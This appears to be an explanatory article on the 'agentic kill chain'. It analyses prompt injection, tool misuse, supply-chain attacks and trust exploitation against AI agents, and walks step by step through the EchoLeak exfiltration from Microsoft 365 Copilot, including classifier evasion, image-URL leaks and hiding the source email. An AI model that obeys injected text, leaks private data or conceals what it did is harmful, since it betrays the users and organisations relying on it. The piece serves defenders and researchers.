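# The agentic kill chain: how attackers turn an organisation's AI agents against it

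## How an AI agent can be turned by the text it reads

The agentic kill chain describes the successive stages by which an outsider can turn an organisation's own AI agents against it. A defender may be able to stop the attack at any of these stages. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Companies use agents to answer customers, manage calendars, write software and sort through security alerts. These agents read a lot of material from outside the company, and many have access to the company's systems. An attacker who inserts the right text into that material may be able to change an agent's goal, then use its tools and exploit employees' trust in it.

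In the attacks described here, the agent belongs to the victim, and the attacker may have no AI, only a way to get text to that agent. Attackers also run their own agents, for instance to search networks for weaknesses, but that is a separate subject. *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, likewise covers attacks on AI systems and leaves out attackers who use AI.

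### The agent loop

A language model on its own turns text into more text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that passes text to the model, carries out the actions the model requests and feeds back the results. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes this as a cycle in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes and updates the state. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue.

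Suppose an office manager asks an assistant agent to book a meeting with a supplier. The program gives the model her request and a list of tools: search the mailbox, read the calendar, create an event, send an email. The model requests a mailbox search for the supplier's last message, and the program runs the search and adds the message to the text the model reads. The message lists the supplier's preferred days, so on the next pass the model requests the calendar, which the program also adds. The model then requests an event for Wednesday at ten, followed by a short confirmation email, and reports that the meeting is in the diary. It chose each step as it went, based on all the text so far, including what the supplier wrote.

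A model's context window contains everything it receives at one step: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results so far. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes MCP as a consistent way for a model to discover and use tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that a tool can send almost any instructions back to the model, and that agents tend to pick tools with persuasive descriptions.

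A program must show that it has access before it can use the mailbox or the calendar. For this, MCP relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. The program receives a token, a string of characters that it presents with each request. In practice, people often grant access more crudely. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agents and identity, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe people who give an agent their own login, developers who equip agents with long-lived keys to outside services, and agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's own account. A long-lived key does not prove who is using it, so anyone who obtains it can use it, and people often leave such keys in plain view in configuration files and logs. The meeting assistant may well have access to the manager's whole mailbox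 and be able to send mail in her name, although its task required only one message and one calendar.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose the supplier's email contains, below the signature, a sentence addressed to the assistant. The manager would see at once that the sentence is part of the email and carries no authority. The model has a weaker basis for that judgement because it receives the manager's request and the supplier's sentence in a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text, and both are in ordinary English.

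Developers put labels around system instructions, user messages and tool output, and train models to rank system instructions above user messages and to treat tool output only as information. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the reason in models' internal activations. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect from those activations which label, such as user or tool output, surrounded a stretch of text. The training text was identical under every label, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label itself. When the researchers relabelled real user messages as tool output, the probes still overwhelmingly classified them as user text. In a further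 test, the researchers planted a command in web pages that an agent was summarising. The more strongly the probes classified the command as user text, the more often the agent carried it out, from hardly ever at the lowest scores to most attempts at the highest. They conclude that models infer who is speaking from the text's style, or even from its description of itself, and that these cues outweigh the label. They probed four mid-sized models, so the explanation may not fully apply to the largest commercial ones.

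### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Attacks that exploit this weakness are called prompt injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman et al., 2026) dates it to September 2022, when the attacker was usually the person typing. In direct prompt injection, a user writes input meant to override the developer's instructions. NVIDIA points out that the effects mostly stay within that user's session. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or the title of a bug report, and does not need to interact with the system. The user is now the victim, and one poisoned page can reach everyone whose application retrieves it.

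Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. They demonstrated it on applications they had built themselves and on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Bing Chat could run in a sidebar of the Edge browser and read whatever page the user had open, and the researchers found that instructions on the page could steer it even when the user couldn't see them. They compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code. They also noticed that an attacker might only need to state a goal, because the model could work out the steps. Some of what they described was still in the future, such as an email assistant that reads a poisoned message and passes it on to the next victim. Such an assistant can send messages, whereas a chatbot in a sidebar could mainly mislead its reader.

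In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that he coined the term "prompt injection" to mean the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context. Many people now take it to mean tricking a chatbot into saying something forbidden, which he calls jailbreaking. He warns that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss the whole issue, because they do not see a chatbot embarrassing its vendor as their problem.

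### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, perhaps the best-understood flaw in web security. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. On a carelessly built website, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL into a form field and the database will run it as a command, sometimes exposing or altering everything it stores. In both attacks, the system treats incoming data as an instruction.

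In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison dangerous because it implies that prompt injection can be fixed the same way. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's input so that the database cannot interpret the input as a command. This works because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. Developers can train the model to distrust such lines, or mark the CV as data, but the model still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.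 He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

The comparison with SQL injection also understates the damage a prompt injection can do. Brodt and colleagues note that an SQL injection mostly affects a database, while a prompt injection can affect anything the application has permission to access.

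David C's point is about guarantees, and models still resist many attacks in practice. In one experiment by Ye and colleagues, all but one of the models ignored a plainly worded injected command nearly every time. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu report that most of the attacks they know of against ChatGPT fail because its training leads it to refuse. But attackers adapt, and when Ye's team added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, most attempts succeeded. Shadwell and Spânu describe a 2025 attack, written as a routine work email, that succeeded half the time in testing. They say the most effective attacks have come to resemble the social engineering that con artists use on people, and that screening incoming text for them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

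A defence with a high success rate can still offer little protection, because an attacker can keep rephrasing an attack until it gets through. Vendors of protective filters often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, but Willison replies that in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

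### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy. The deputy is a program with legitimate authority, and an attacker who lacks that authority gets the program to use it on their behalf, without having to steal its credentials.

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a hypothetical company that uses an agent for purchasing and, to reduce friction, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the company is slow to discover the attack.

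Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that designers should plan around that. He measures the harm from a successful injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. By that measure, the meeting assistant's permissions matter at least as much as its resistance to manipulation.

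For one kind of harm, the theft of data, Willison offers a quick test. An agent is exposed when it combines three capabilities, which he calls the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

The meeting assistant's mailbox alone gives it the whole trifecta, because the mailbox holds private correspondence, anyone can write to it, and the agent can send mail from it. Stolen text can also leave in much less obvious ways than by email, such as in the web address used to load an image or in a link that the agent gives the user to click.

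Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers have found this kind of hole, among them Microsoft 365 Copilot, the target of the EchoLeak attack. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. He worries more about people who assemble their own set of tools, which MCP encourages them to do. One tool may read private files and another fetch web pages, and no vendor can protect the combination. A single product can also have all the abilities an attack needs. The official MCP server of the code-hosting site GitHub could read public bug reports, open private code and publish changes.

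The trifecta leaves out sabotage. A hijacked agent can delete records without having secrets to steal or a channel to the outside. Shadwell and Spânu, writing for OpenAI, give a broader account in which an attacker needs a source, meaning some way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Sending a message, making a payment or running a command can each be a sink.

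### The original kill chain

The practice of dividing an intrusion into stages is older than language models. US military doctrine described the targeting of an enemy as a chain of six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin adapted the idea to computer networks, drawing on intrusions that their employer, the defence company Lockheed Martin, observed between 2004 and 2010. Their chain has seven stages. In reconnaissance, the attacker researches and selects a target. In weaponisation, the attacker combines a remote-access program with an exploit, often inside a PDF or Office document. Delivery brings this package to the victim by email attachment, website or USB stick, and exploitation triggers the code. Installation leaves a back door to keep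 access, and command and control opens a channel from the infected machine to the attacker's server. The last stage is actions on objectives, typically the theft of data. Since the attacker has to complete every stage, they argued, "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". They still wanted defences at many stages, because intruders return with improvements, and even a brand-new exploit fails if it arrives by a route that the defender already blocks. The argument holds only to the extent that the attacker needs every stage. An attacker targeting the meeting assistant could skip several, including installing a back door and opening a channel into the network, because the company already runs a program that reads strangers' mail and acts with the manager's access.

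## The four stages and the other staged models of agent attacks

The agentic kill chain has four stages: goal hijack, tool misuse, supply-chain code execution and human-agent trust exploitation. Their names come from the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of what OWASP (2025) considers the most critical security risks of AI agents. OWASP is a non-profit best known for a similar list of web application flaws. It credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies with input to the agent list, and its review board included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute.

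The ten entries are coded ASI01 to ASI10, after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. The kill chain's four stages use five of them, because the supply-chain code execution stage combines two entries. John Sotiropoulos, the list's co-lead, explains each entry with an example in his slides, *Agentic Security* (2026). *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, has a rule for when each code applies.

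### Goal hijack

In a goal hijack (ASI01), the agent starts to pursue an objective the attacker supplied. *The Agent Incident Registry* uses the code when an attacker's instructions or content redirect the agent's objective, its decisions or the path it takes. The code does not apply if hostile text reaches the agent but does not redirect it. If the meeting assistant reads the sentence below the supplier's signature and only books the meeting, the attacker has attempted a prompt injection but has not hijacked the agent.

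The attacker needs a place to put text that the agent will read, and wording that the model will follow. Sotiropoulos mentions PDFs, emails, retrieved documents and the output of other agents as possible places. With both, the attacker can influence the agent's plan.

The attacker's wording may not need to be clever. Brodt and colleagues point out that models are trained to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker who asks for something the model would do anyway may only have to get the request into its input. The meeting assistant sends emails all day, so a request to send one more may not seem harmful.

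### Tool misuse

In tool misuse (ASI02), the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way while staying within its permissions. Sotiropoulos describes, for example, a tool that accepts requests in ordinary language, such as a request to clear out old items and summarise the result. An attacker supplies input that makes current records look old. The agent deletes them, then sends the summary and the affected data outside the company with its email tool, which it also has permission to use.

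To do this, the attacker needs an agent with a useful tool and some influence over which tool the agent picks or what it passes to the tool. The attacker gets an effect in the real world, carried out with the owner's authority. Access controls don't stop the attack because the agent is allowed to take each action.

Tool misuse usually follows from a goal hijack, but it can happen without one. In Sotiropoulos's example, the agent is still trying to clear out old records, and the attacker has changed only what counts as old. The OWASP entry also covers accidents, which don't belong in a kill chain because they involve no attacker. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) lists ambiguous prompts and excessive permissions as causes alongside poisoned input.

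### Supply-chain code execution

This stage combines agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) with unexpected code execution (ASI05). OWASP's definition of the supply-chain entry, quoted by disesdi in the AI security newsletter *Angles of Attack*, covers third-party agents, tools and related material that may be "malicious, compromised, or tampered with in transit". Skills (installable bundles of instructions for an agent), software packages, MCP servers and updates all fall under it. The code-execution entry covers agents that write or run unsafe code during a task.

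Code execution and malicious components can each occur without the other. Sotiropoulos illustrates code execution with an attack he credits to the firm Positive Security, which targeted Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent. A routine task leads the agent to a web page the attacker controls, and text on the page gets it to download and run a script. The script then escapes from the container meant to isolate it and runs on the host computer. Nobody had tampered with any component of Auto-GPT. Conversely, a hostile skill may contain written instructions but no code. The kill chain's version of the stage requires the hostile code or instructions to arrive in something the agent or its users trust.

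The attacker must therefore get a component into the victim's installation, either by publishing one that looks useful or by taking over one that people already use. Hostile code gives the attacker a large advantage because they no longer have to persuade a model of anything. It runs with whatever rights the installing program has, and the same package may reach everyone else who installs it. Few organisations can avoid this exposure entirely, and disesdi cannot think of an agent architecture without third-party components.

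OWASP's own example shows how easily this category overlaps with goal hijack. Sotiropoulos describes a GitHub tool that returns attacker-crafted output suggesting further actions. The agent mistakes this output for guidance and carries out the actions with its own credentials. The tool in that account only passes on the attacker's text, much as the meeting assistant's mailbox does, so the case would fit just as well under ASI01.

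### Human-agent trust exploitation

In human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09), a person approves or accepts something harmful because a trusted agent presented it. Sotiropoulos describes an attacker who plants false information in an assistant's memory, which influences the assistant's check of a supplier payment against policy requirements. The assistant tells a finance employee that the payment is safe because it has verified those requirements, and the employee approves the fraudulent payment.

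The attacker needs influence over what the agent reports, and a person who can do something the agent cannot do alone. The attacker gains that person's authority and an approval in an employee's name, which may delay suspicion. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) also places attacks that rely on decision fatigue here. People who must approve many requests may stop examining them, and an attacker can exploit this without elaborate deception.

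*The Agent Incident Registry* applies the code only when the human takes the consequential action. If the payments agent sends the money by itself, the code does not apply, however much the company trusted the agent. The code also covers cases where an employee acts on incorrect output from an agent that nobody attacked.

### Excess privilege and poisoned memory

Two further entries strengthen the chain without being stages of it. Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) concerns agents with more authority than they should have. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant with a powerful GitHub token accidentally passes the token along when it hands a task to a less privileged coordinating agent. An attacker who can send the second agent a request can then get it to delete a private code repository or make the repository public. This is another example of the confused deputy problem. The agent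 already has the extra authority when the attacker arrives, and that authority increases the damage that tool misuse can do.

Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) makes a goal hijack last, which in security is called persistence. Many agents keep summaries, notes or retrieved documents for later tasks. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which crafted text enters the assistant's long-term memory and influences its behaviour weeks later. Closing the session does not end such an attack, and the original email or web page may be gone by the time the harm appears.

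The remaining three entries play little part in the four stages. Insecure communication between agents (ASI07) and cascading failures (ASI08) mainly concern systems with several agents. Rogue agents (ASI10) may deviate from their purpose without any outsider involved.

### How a list became a chain

OWASP published a list of separate risks, and its numbers do not describe a sequence. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* calls the list ranked, which would make the numbers an order of priority. The post that announced the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, goes through the risks one at a time and gives a separate incident for most of them. *The Agent Incident Registry* uses the codes as a searchable index of mechanisms. It applied them to 451 records and gave each record every code that fitted.

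Ten days after the list came out, TechRepublic described the risks as a chain in which goal hijack could lead to tool misuse, then to cascading failures, and finally to people trusting the agent too much. Lakera, which sells AI security products, goes further. It writes that the risks "are not independent categories" but a progression, and arranges them in four phases. First, the attacker hijacks the agent's goal or poisons its memory. The agent then acts on the altered goal or memory through its tools and inherited privileges. Next, the compromise spreads through other agents and shared components. Finally, the organisation can no longer contain it.

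These two readings disagree about human trust, which TechRepublic puts at the end and Lakera doesn't treat as a phase. Lakera places the supply chain third, as a means of spreading, but an attacker can equally use a hostile component to get in. Lakera's claim that every breach of an agent starts with a change in the agent's beliefs is therefore too strong, because a malicious package can run code during installation, before the model has read anything from the attacker.

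The link from goal hijack to tool misuse is the most convincing part of the sequence, because a hijacked agent needs some way to act. Supply-chain code execution can come before both stages or not happen at all. Human-agent trust exploitation matters mostly where there is a person between the agent and the harmful action.

### A constructed fraud

*The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, 2026) uses the same name for a different set of four phases. It illustrates them with the "Poisoned Concierge", a fictional financial fraud that passes through several cooperating agents. A smaller fictional fraud of the same general kind can show how these phases relate to the OWASP stages.

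Suppose the office manager's assistant can now update supplier records, and that it passes invoices to a second agent, which prepares payments. An attacker sends an invoice in a supplier's name and adds text telling the assistant that the supplier has changed banks and that the record needs correcting before the next payment. The assistant accepts this as part of its job, which is the goal hijack. Piccardo and colleagues would count two phases so far: *semantic infection*, when the text entered the context window, and *cognitive compromise*, when it changed the assistant's plan.

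The assistant then edits the supplier's account number and asks the payments agent to prepare the transfer. Both are permitted uses of its tools, so this is tool misuse. The payments agent confirms that the request came from the assistant. Piccardo and colleagues see a general gap in Agent-to-Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for delegating tasks between agents. A2A verifies who is asking but has no mechanism for checking why, or whether the request suits that agent's role. The researchers call the movement from one agent to the next *agency propagation*.

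The fraud can succeed without supply-chain code execution. But an attacker who wanted more than one payment might have the invoice recommend an add-on for reading the supplier's files. If the assistant installed the add-on, hostile code in it could copy the keys stored on the machine for the attacker to use directly.

Finally, a finance officer must approve the transfer. The payments agent reports that the bank details on the invoice match the supplier record, which they do because the assistant changed the record. The officer trusts the report and approves the transfer, which is an example of human-agent trust exploitation. The money then leaves the account, an irreversible effect that Piccardo and colleagues call *systemic execution*.

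Each log entry would show an authorised agent or employee doing something permitted. Piccardo and colleagues argue from an invented scenario that conventional security controls would not detect such an attack. The scenario can show that the steps are compatible, but not how often a model would accept the false bank details or how often a finance officer would ring the supplier before paying.

### Other ways to divide an attack

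Several groups have drawn up their own stages for attacks on agents. Brodt and colleagues treat injected prompts as a kind of malware, which they call promptware, and compare their seven-stage chain for it with 36 studies and incidents. NVIDIA has a five-stage model for AI applications in general. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) derives six stages for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's computer and take messages from services such as Slack. Five of the six come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of intruders' tactics. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a survey that identifies 284 distinct attacks in 98 sources, describes a six-stage lifecycle.

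| Model | Stages | No separate stage for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agentic kill chain, from OWASP's entries | Goal hijack; tool misuse; supply-chain code execution; human-agent trust exploitation | Preparation, persistence, spread to other agents |
| Brodt and colleagues | Initial access; privilege escalation; reconnaissance; persistence; command and control; lateral movement; actions on objective | Supply-chain code, human approval |
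| Piccardo and colleagues | Semantic infection; cognitive compromise; agency propagation; systemic execution | Preparation, persistence, human approval |
| NVIDIA | Recon; poison; hijack; persist; impact, with a loop called iterate/pivot | Supply-chain code, human approval |
| Suwansathit and colleagues | Initial access; context manipulation; execution; credential access; privilege escalation; impact | Preparation, persistence, human approval |
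| Truong-Le and colleagues | Insertion; exposure and selection; interpretation and planning; activation and action; persistence and propagation; detection, containment and recovery | Preparation, human approval |

There are also narrower chains. The one in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) covers only agents that test other systems' security.

**Preparation.** The four OWASP-based stages begin when the agent is already under the attacker's influence. NVIDIA's stages begin earlier, when the attacker studies which data can reach the model, which tools it has and where its safeguards are. In NVIDIA's example, the target is an application that uses a company database to answer questions. The attacker learns from documentation that the database holds valuable information behind access controls, and finds by experiment that it also takes in public forum comments. They also discover that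 the system does not remove certain invisible characters, so they can hide instructions in an innocent-looking comment. When another user asks about the comment's topic, the application retrieves the comment along with confidential documents. The model encodes the documents in its answer, and the user's browser sends them to the attacker when it displays the page.

Brodt and colleagues put reconnaissance after the break-in, because the injected prompt can make the agent find out what it has access to. The two accounts are compatible, since an attacker can learn enough from outside to place the prompt, then use the agent to find out the rest.

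**Getting in and taking over.** OWASP's goal hijack covers everything from the attacker's text to the agent's changed plan, which several of the other staged models divide up. For Brodt and colleagues, prompt injection is complete once the text is in the context window. They treat getting the model to do what it would normally refuse as a separate stage, and compare it to privilege escalation on an ordinary computer, where an intruder moves from a limited account to a more powerful one. A model has no such accounts, so "privilege" here means how readily it will use abilities it was trained or instructed to withhold.

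Piccardo and colleagues express a similar division in a formula. They write *C*ₜ for the contents of the context window at time *t*, and have the attacker maximise *p*(payload ∈ *C*ₜ), the probability that the hostile text is in the window at that time, subject to two conditions. The text must affect what the model generates in later steps, and nobody must detect it as malicious. The formula measures only delivery, and the difficult part of the attack is meeting the two conditions. Their next phase begins when the text has altered the agent's goals, beliefs or plans. Separating delivery from effect is useful to a defender because filtering the mailbox and training the model to resist what gets through are different jobs.

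They match their phases to the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of decision-making from military strategy. The match is loose because "Impact", which they pair with systemic execution, is not part of that loop, and because they assign MCP to observation although agents also use it to act.

Suwansathit and colleagues call the takeover *context manipulation* and say it has no equivalent in MITRE ATT&CK, because the attacker controls what the model treats as true without running any code or bypassing a policy. Con artists have long deceived employees in much the same way, so the main novelty is that the target is software. Of the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, only 11 concerned the context window and 28 the distribution of plugins and skills. The component that connects OpenClaw's parts accounted for 121, and the handling of incoming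 messages for 119, largely because OpenClaw identified senders by details that the senders could change. Advisories count reported flaws, not attacks, and a model's general tendency to follow injected text is hard to report as a fixable flaw. Even so, someone who secured OpenClaw only against the four OWASP-based stages could miss many ordinary software flaws.

**Extra authority.** The same study treats credential access and privilege escalation as separate stages, whereas the four-stage chain treats excess privilege as a condition. Both descriptions can be right, because some agents have too much access from the start, like the assistant with the whole mailbox, while others let the attacker gain more. Suwansathit and colleagues note that on agent systems, gaining more access often means rewriting the policy that determines which commands the agent may run.

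Truong-Le and colleagues separate the insertion of hostile content from its activation, which may happen much later and in a different component. For example, an attacker might publish a poisoned skill in March that an agent finds in April and first uses in May. Brodt and colleagues describe a shorter delay, in which an injected instruction waits for an ordinary event, such as the user saying thanks, before it takes effect. Such a delay can defeat designs that stop an agent from changing its plan while it handles untrusted data. In NVIDIA's database example, the attacker needs no extra step to persist, because the forum comment stays in the database and can affect every later user who asks about its topic.

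Piccardo and colleagues limit their model to agents that have lasting memory and carry out plans over several sessions, where they expect delayed attacks to matter most. The OWASP-based chain has no stage for delay, although poisoned memory can extend any of its four stages. An investigator who overlooks a possible delay would tend to look for the cause of an incident in whatever the agent had just read.

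**Loops and skipped stages.** An attack on an agent may not go through the stages of a chain once and in order. NVIDIA adds a loop for agents, in which an attacker uses one hijack to poison more data, change the agent's goals or make it fetch new instructions each time it runs. NVIDIA's database application is too simple for this loop because it follows a fixed sequence of steps. Brodt and colleagues have separate stages for this kind of remote control and for spreading to other systems, but they warn that attackers may skip stages, combine them or carry them out at the same time. They describe their chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". A defender who blocks one stage may therefore miss an attack that skips it.

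Truong-Le and colleagues end their lifecycle with detection, containment and recovery, which are the defender's actions. Their model therefore follows an incident to its end, and an attacker does not have to complete the last stage.

Only the OWASP-based chain has a stage for the person who approves an agent's actions. In the other models, people appear mostly as a safeguard. NVIDIA recommends human approval for sensitive actions, and Truong-Le and colleagues class it as a control that limits the damage of a successful attack. The finance officer in the invented fraud was a safeguard of this kind, and the attacker got past the officer by changing the record the payment was checked against.

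## EchoLeak: an office assistant redirected by one email

In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's private data by sending an employee a single email. They named the attack EchoLeak and published it that June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. It is the clearest known case of goal hijack because the attacker needed no malware or stolen password. Unlike in the invented fraud, where the finance officer gave approval, nobody had to approve anything.

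The main evidence is the discoverers' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) of George Washington University later matched each step of the attack to the protection it defeated. They worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack.

Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the company data that the employee is allowed to see, including emails, stored files, internal websites and chats. It then passes the most relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. Ravia calls Copilot a chatbot, and at the time it could do little on its own. For example, it could not send an email by itself. Only employees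 could ask it questions, but anyone could email an employee, and Copilot searched those emails too.

### From the inbox to the context window

The email first had to get past Microsoft's filters. It contained only text, so an ordinary malware scan had nothing to detect. Microsoft also ran a classifier trained to recognise indirect prompt injection and keep it away from the model. The researchers evaded the classifier by wording the email as if its instructions were meant for the human recipient. Colleagues and suppliers often email each other requests, so a classifier strict enough to stop every such email would probably stop a lot of legitimate mail too. Ravia also blames a shortage of realistic training examples.

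The email then had to turn up in a search. Search systems of this type commonly represent each passage of text as a point in a mathematical space, with similar meanings close together, and return the passages nearest to the question. An email about one narrow subject would surface only when somebody asked about that subject, so the researchers wrote different parts of theirs to match different everyday questions. They did not know how Copilot's search worked. Their demonstration email did surface for various topics, but Ravia gives no figure for how often.

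No protection blocked this step. Copilot respected the employee's permissions, but she was allowed to read both her own mail and the company's internal files, so a stranger's text could enter the context window alongside confidential documents. Reddy and Gujral consider this a breach of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires.

Once the email was in the context window, the model followed its instructions to pick out the most sensitive information available and build it into a web address. The attacker did not have to know what the company's secrets were or where it kept them, because the model could find them. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source lead the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. It is another case of the confused deputy. Anything in the context window could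 leak, including the earlier conversation and any files Copilot had retrieved.

### From the answer to the attacker's server

Copilot had no tool for sending data to an outsider, so the researchers used its answer to get the data out. If the answer contained a web address with the data in it, a browser requesting that address would send the data to whoever ran the server.

Microsoft had anticipated this, and removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before the user saw them. But Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format its answers, has several ways to write a link, and the filter missed some of the less common ones. This gave the researchers an attack that worked if the employee clicked the link.

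They removed the need for a click by replacing the link with an image, which browsers load automatically. But another protection, the content security policy, limits the sites from which a page may load content, and the attacker's server was not on the approved list. The list did include several of Microsoft's own services, so the researchers looked for one that would fetch an outside address on request. The first they found worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The second, which belonged to Teams, did not require an invitation. The browser contacted an approved Microsoft address, and Microsoft's service forwarded the request to the attacker with the stolen data inside it.

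Copilot normally also names the sources of its answers, which might have led a suspicious employee to the email, so the researchers included an instruction not to mention the email. Reddy and Gujral think the victim would have noticed, at most, what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft (2025) divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. It prefers deterministic defences where possible. The classifier was probabilistic, and a determined team unsurprisingly got around it. The link filter and the list of approved sites were deterministic, but they also failed, because such rules stop only what they cover and neither covered every route by which an answer could cause a request to an outside server.

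This kind of gap was already known in November 2023, when Willison's *Hacking Google Bard* described how a shared Google document could make Google's chatbot leak data through an image. Google allowed images only from its own domain, but an attacker could collect the data with a scripting service that Google hosted there. This makes it hard to accept Reddy and Gujral's statement that people largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at the hostile document or severely limited what an attacker could steal.

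### Why nobody had to click or approve anything

A zero-click attack succeeds without the victim opening a message, following a link or granting a permission. The term comes from attacks on mobile phones. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, applied it to agents in an interview for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025).

The attack worked only if the victim used Copilot. Goldman's article describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, but in both Ravia's account and Reddy and Gujral's, the attack begins when an employee asks Copilot a question and its search brings up the email. So the attacker could not choose when the attack began. This gave regular users little protection, since they ask Copilot questions routinely.

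Microsoft requires the user's approval for some Copilot actions. In Outlook, for instance, Copilot can draft a message, but the user has to send it. According to Microsoft's documentation, other Copilot actions that could change content or send it out also need approval. In EchoLeak, Copilot only searched the company's data and wrote an answer, as the employee had asked. Her browser sent the data out when it displayed the answer, so the approval requirement did not apply.

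### Severity, repair and known use

EchoLeak is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, and GCVE (2025) hosts a copy of the public record. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and NIST rated it 7.5 (high). Both agree that an attacker could exploit it over the internet with little difficulty, without an account or any action by the user. Microsoft rated it higher because it also judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data.

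Such scores depend heavily on whether the victim has to click on something. In June 2026, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described another chain of flaws in Copilot, found by the security company Varonis, that could expose emails, login codes and private files after the victim clicked one link. Varonis considered it critical. Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, and cited the click as a mitigating factor, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026). How much protection the click provides is debatable, since many people click on links in emails.

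Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak, which Gruss told Goldman was very long for a flaw of this kind. It attempted a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Gruss attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Microsoft made the final fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Before then, as far as Ravia knows, company administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack.

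Nobody has reported the use of EchoLeak against real customers. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, Aim knew of no victims, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 14 June 2025. This evidence is reasonably good, though much of it depends on Microsoft's own records. When Microsoft later connected Copilot to its security product Defender, it acknowledged that customers' security teams had until then been unable to see attempted prompt injections. Companies would therefore have had difficulty checking for themselves whether they had been targeted.

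### Two objectives at once

In EchoLeak, the hijacked agent still completed the user's task. Suppose an employee asks Copilot how much parental leave she can take. The search returns the company's leave policy, a file with staff salaries and the attacker's email. Copilot correctly tells her that she can take 20 weeks, but its answer also contains an image whose address includes the salaries. She has no reason to complain about the answer, and someone checking whether Copilot's answers were accurate would find nothing wrong either.

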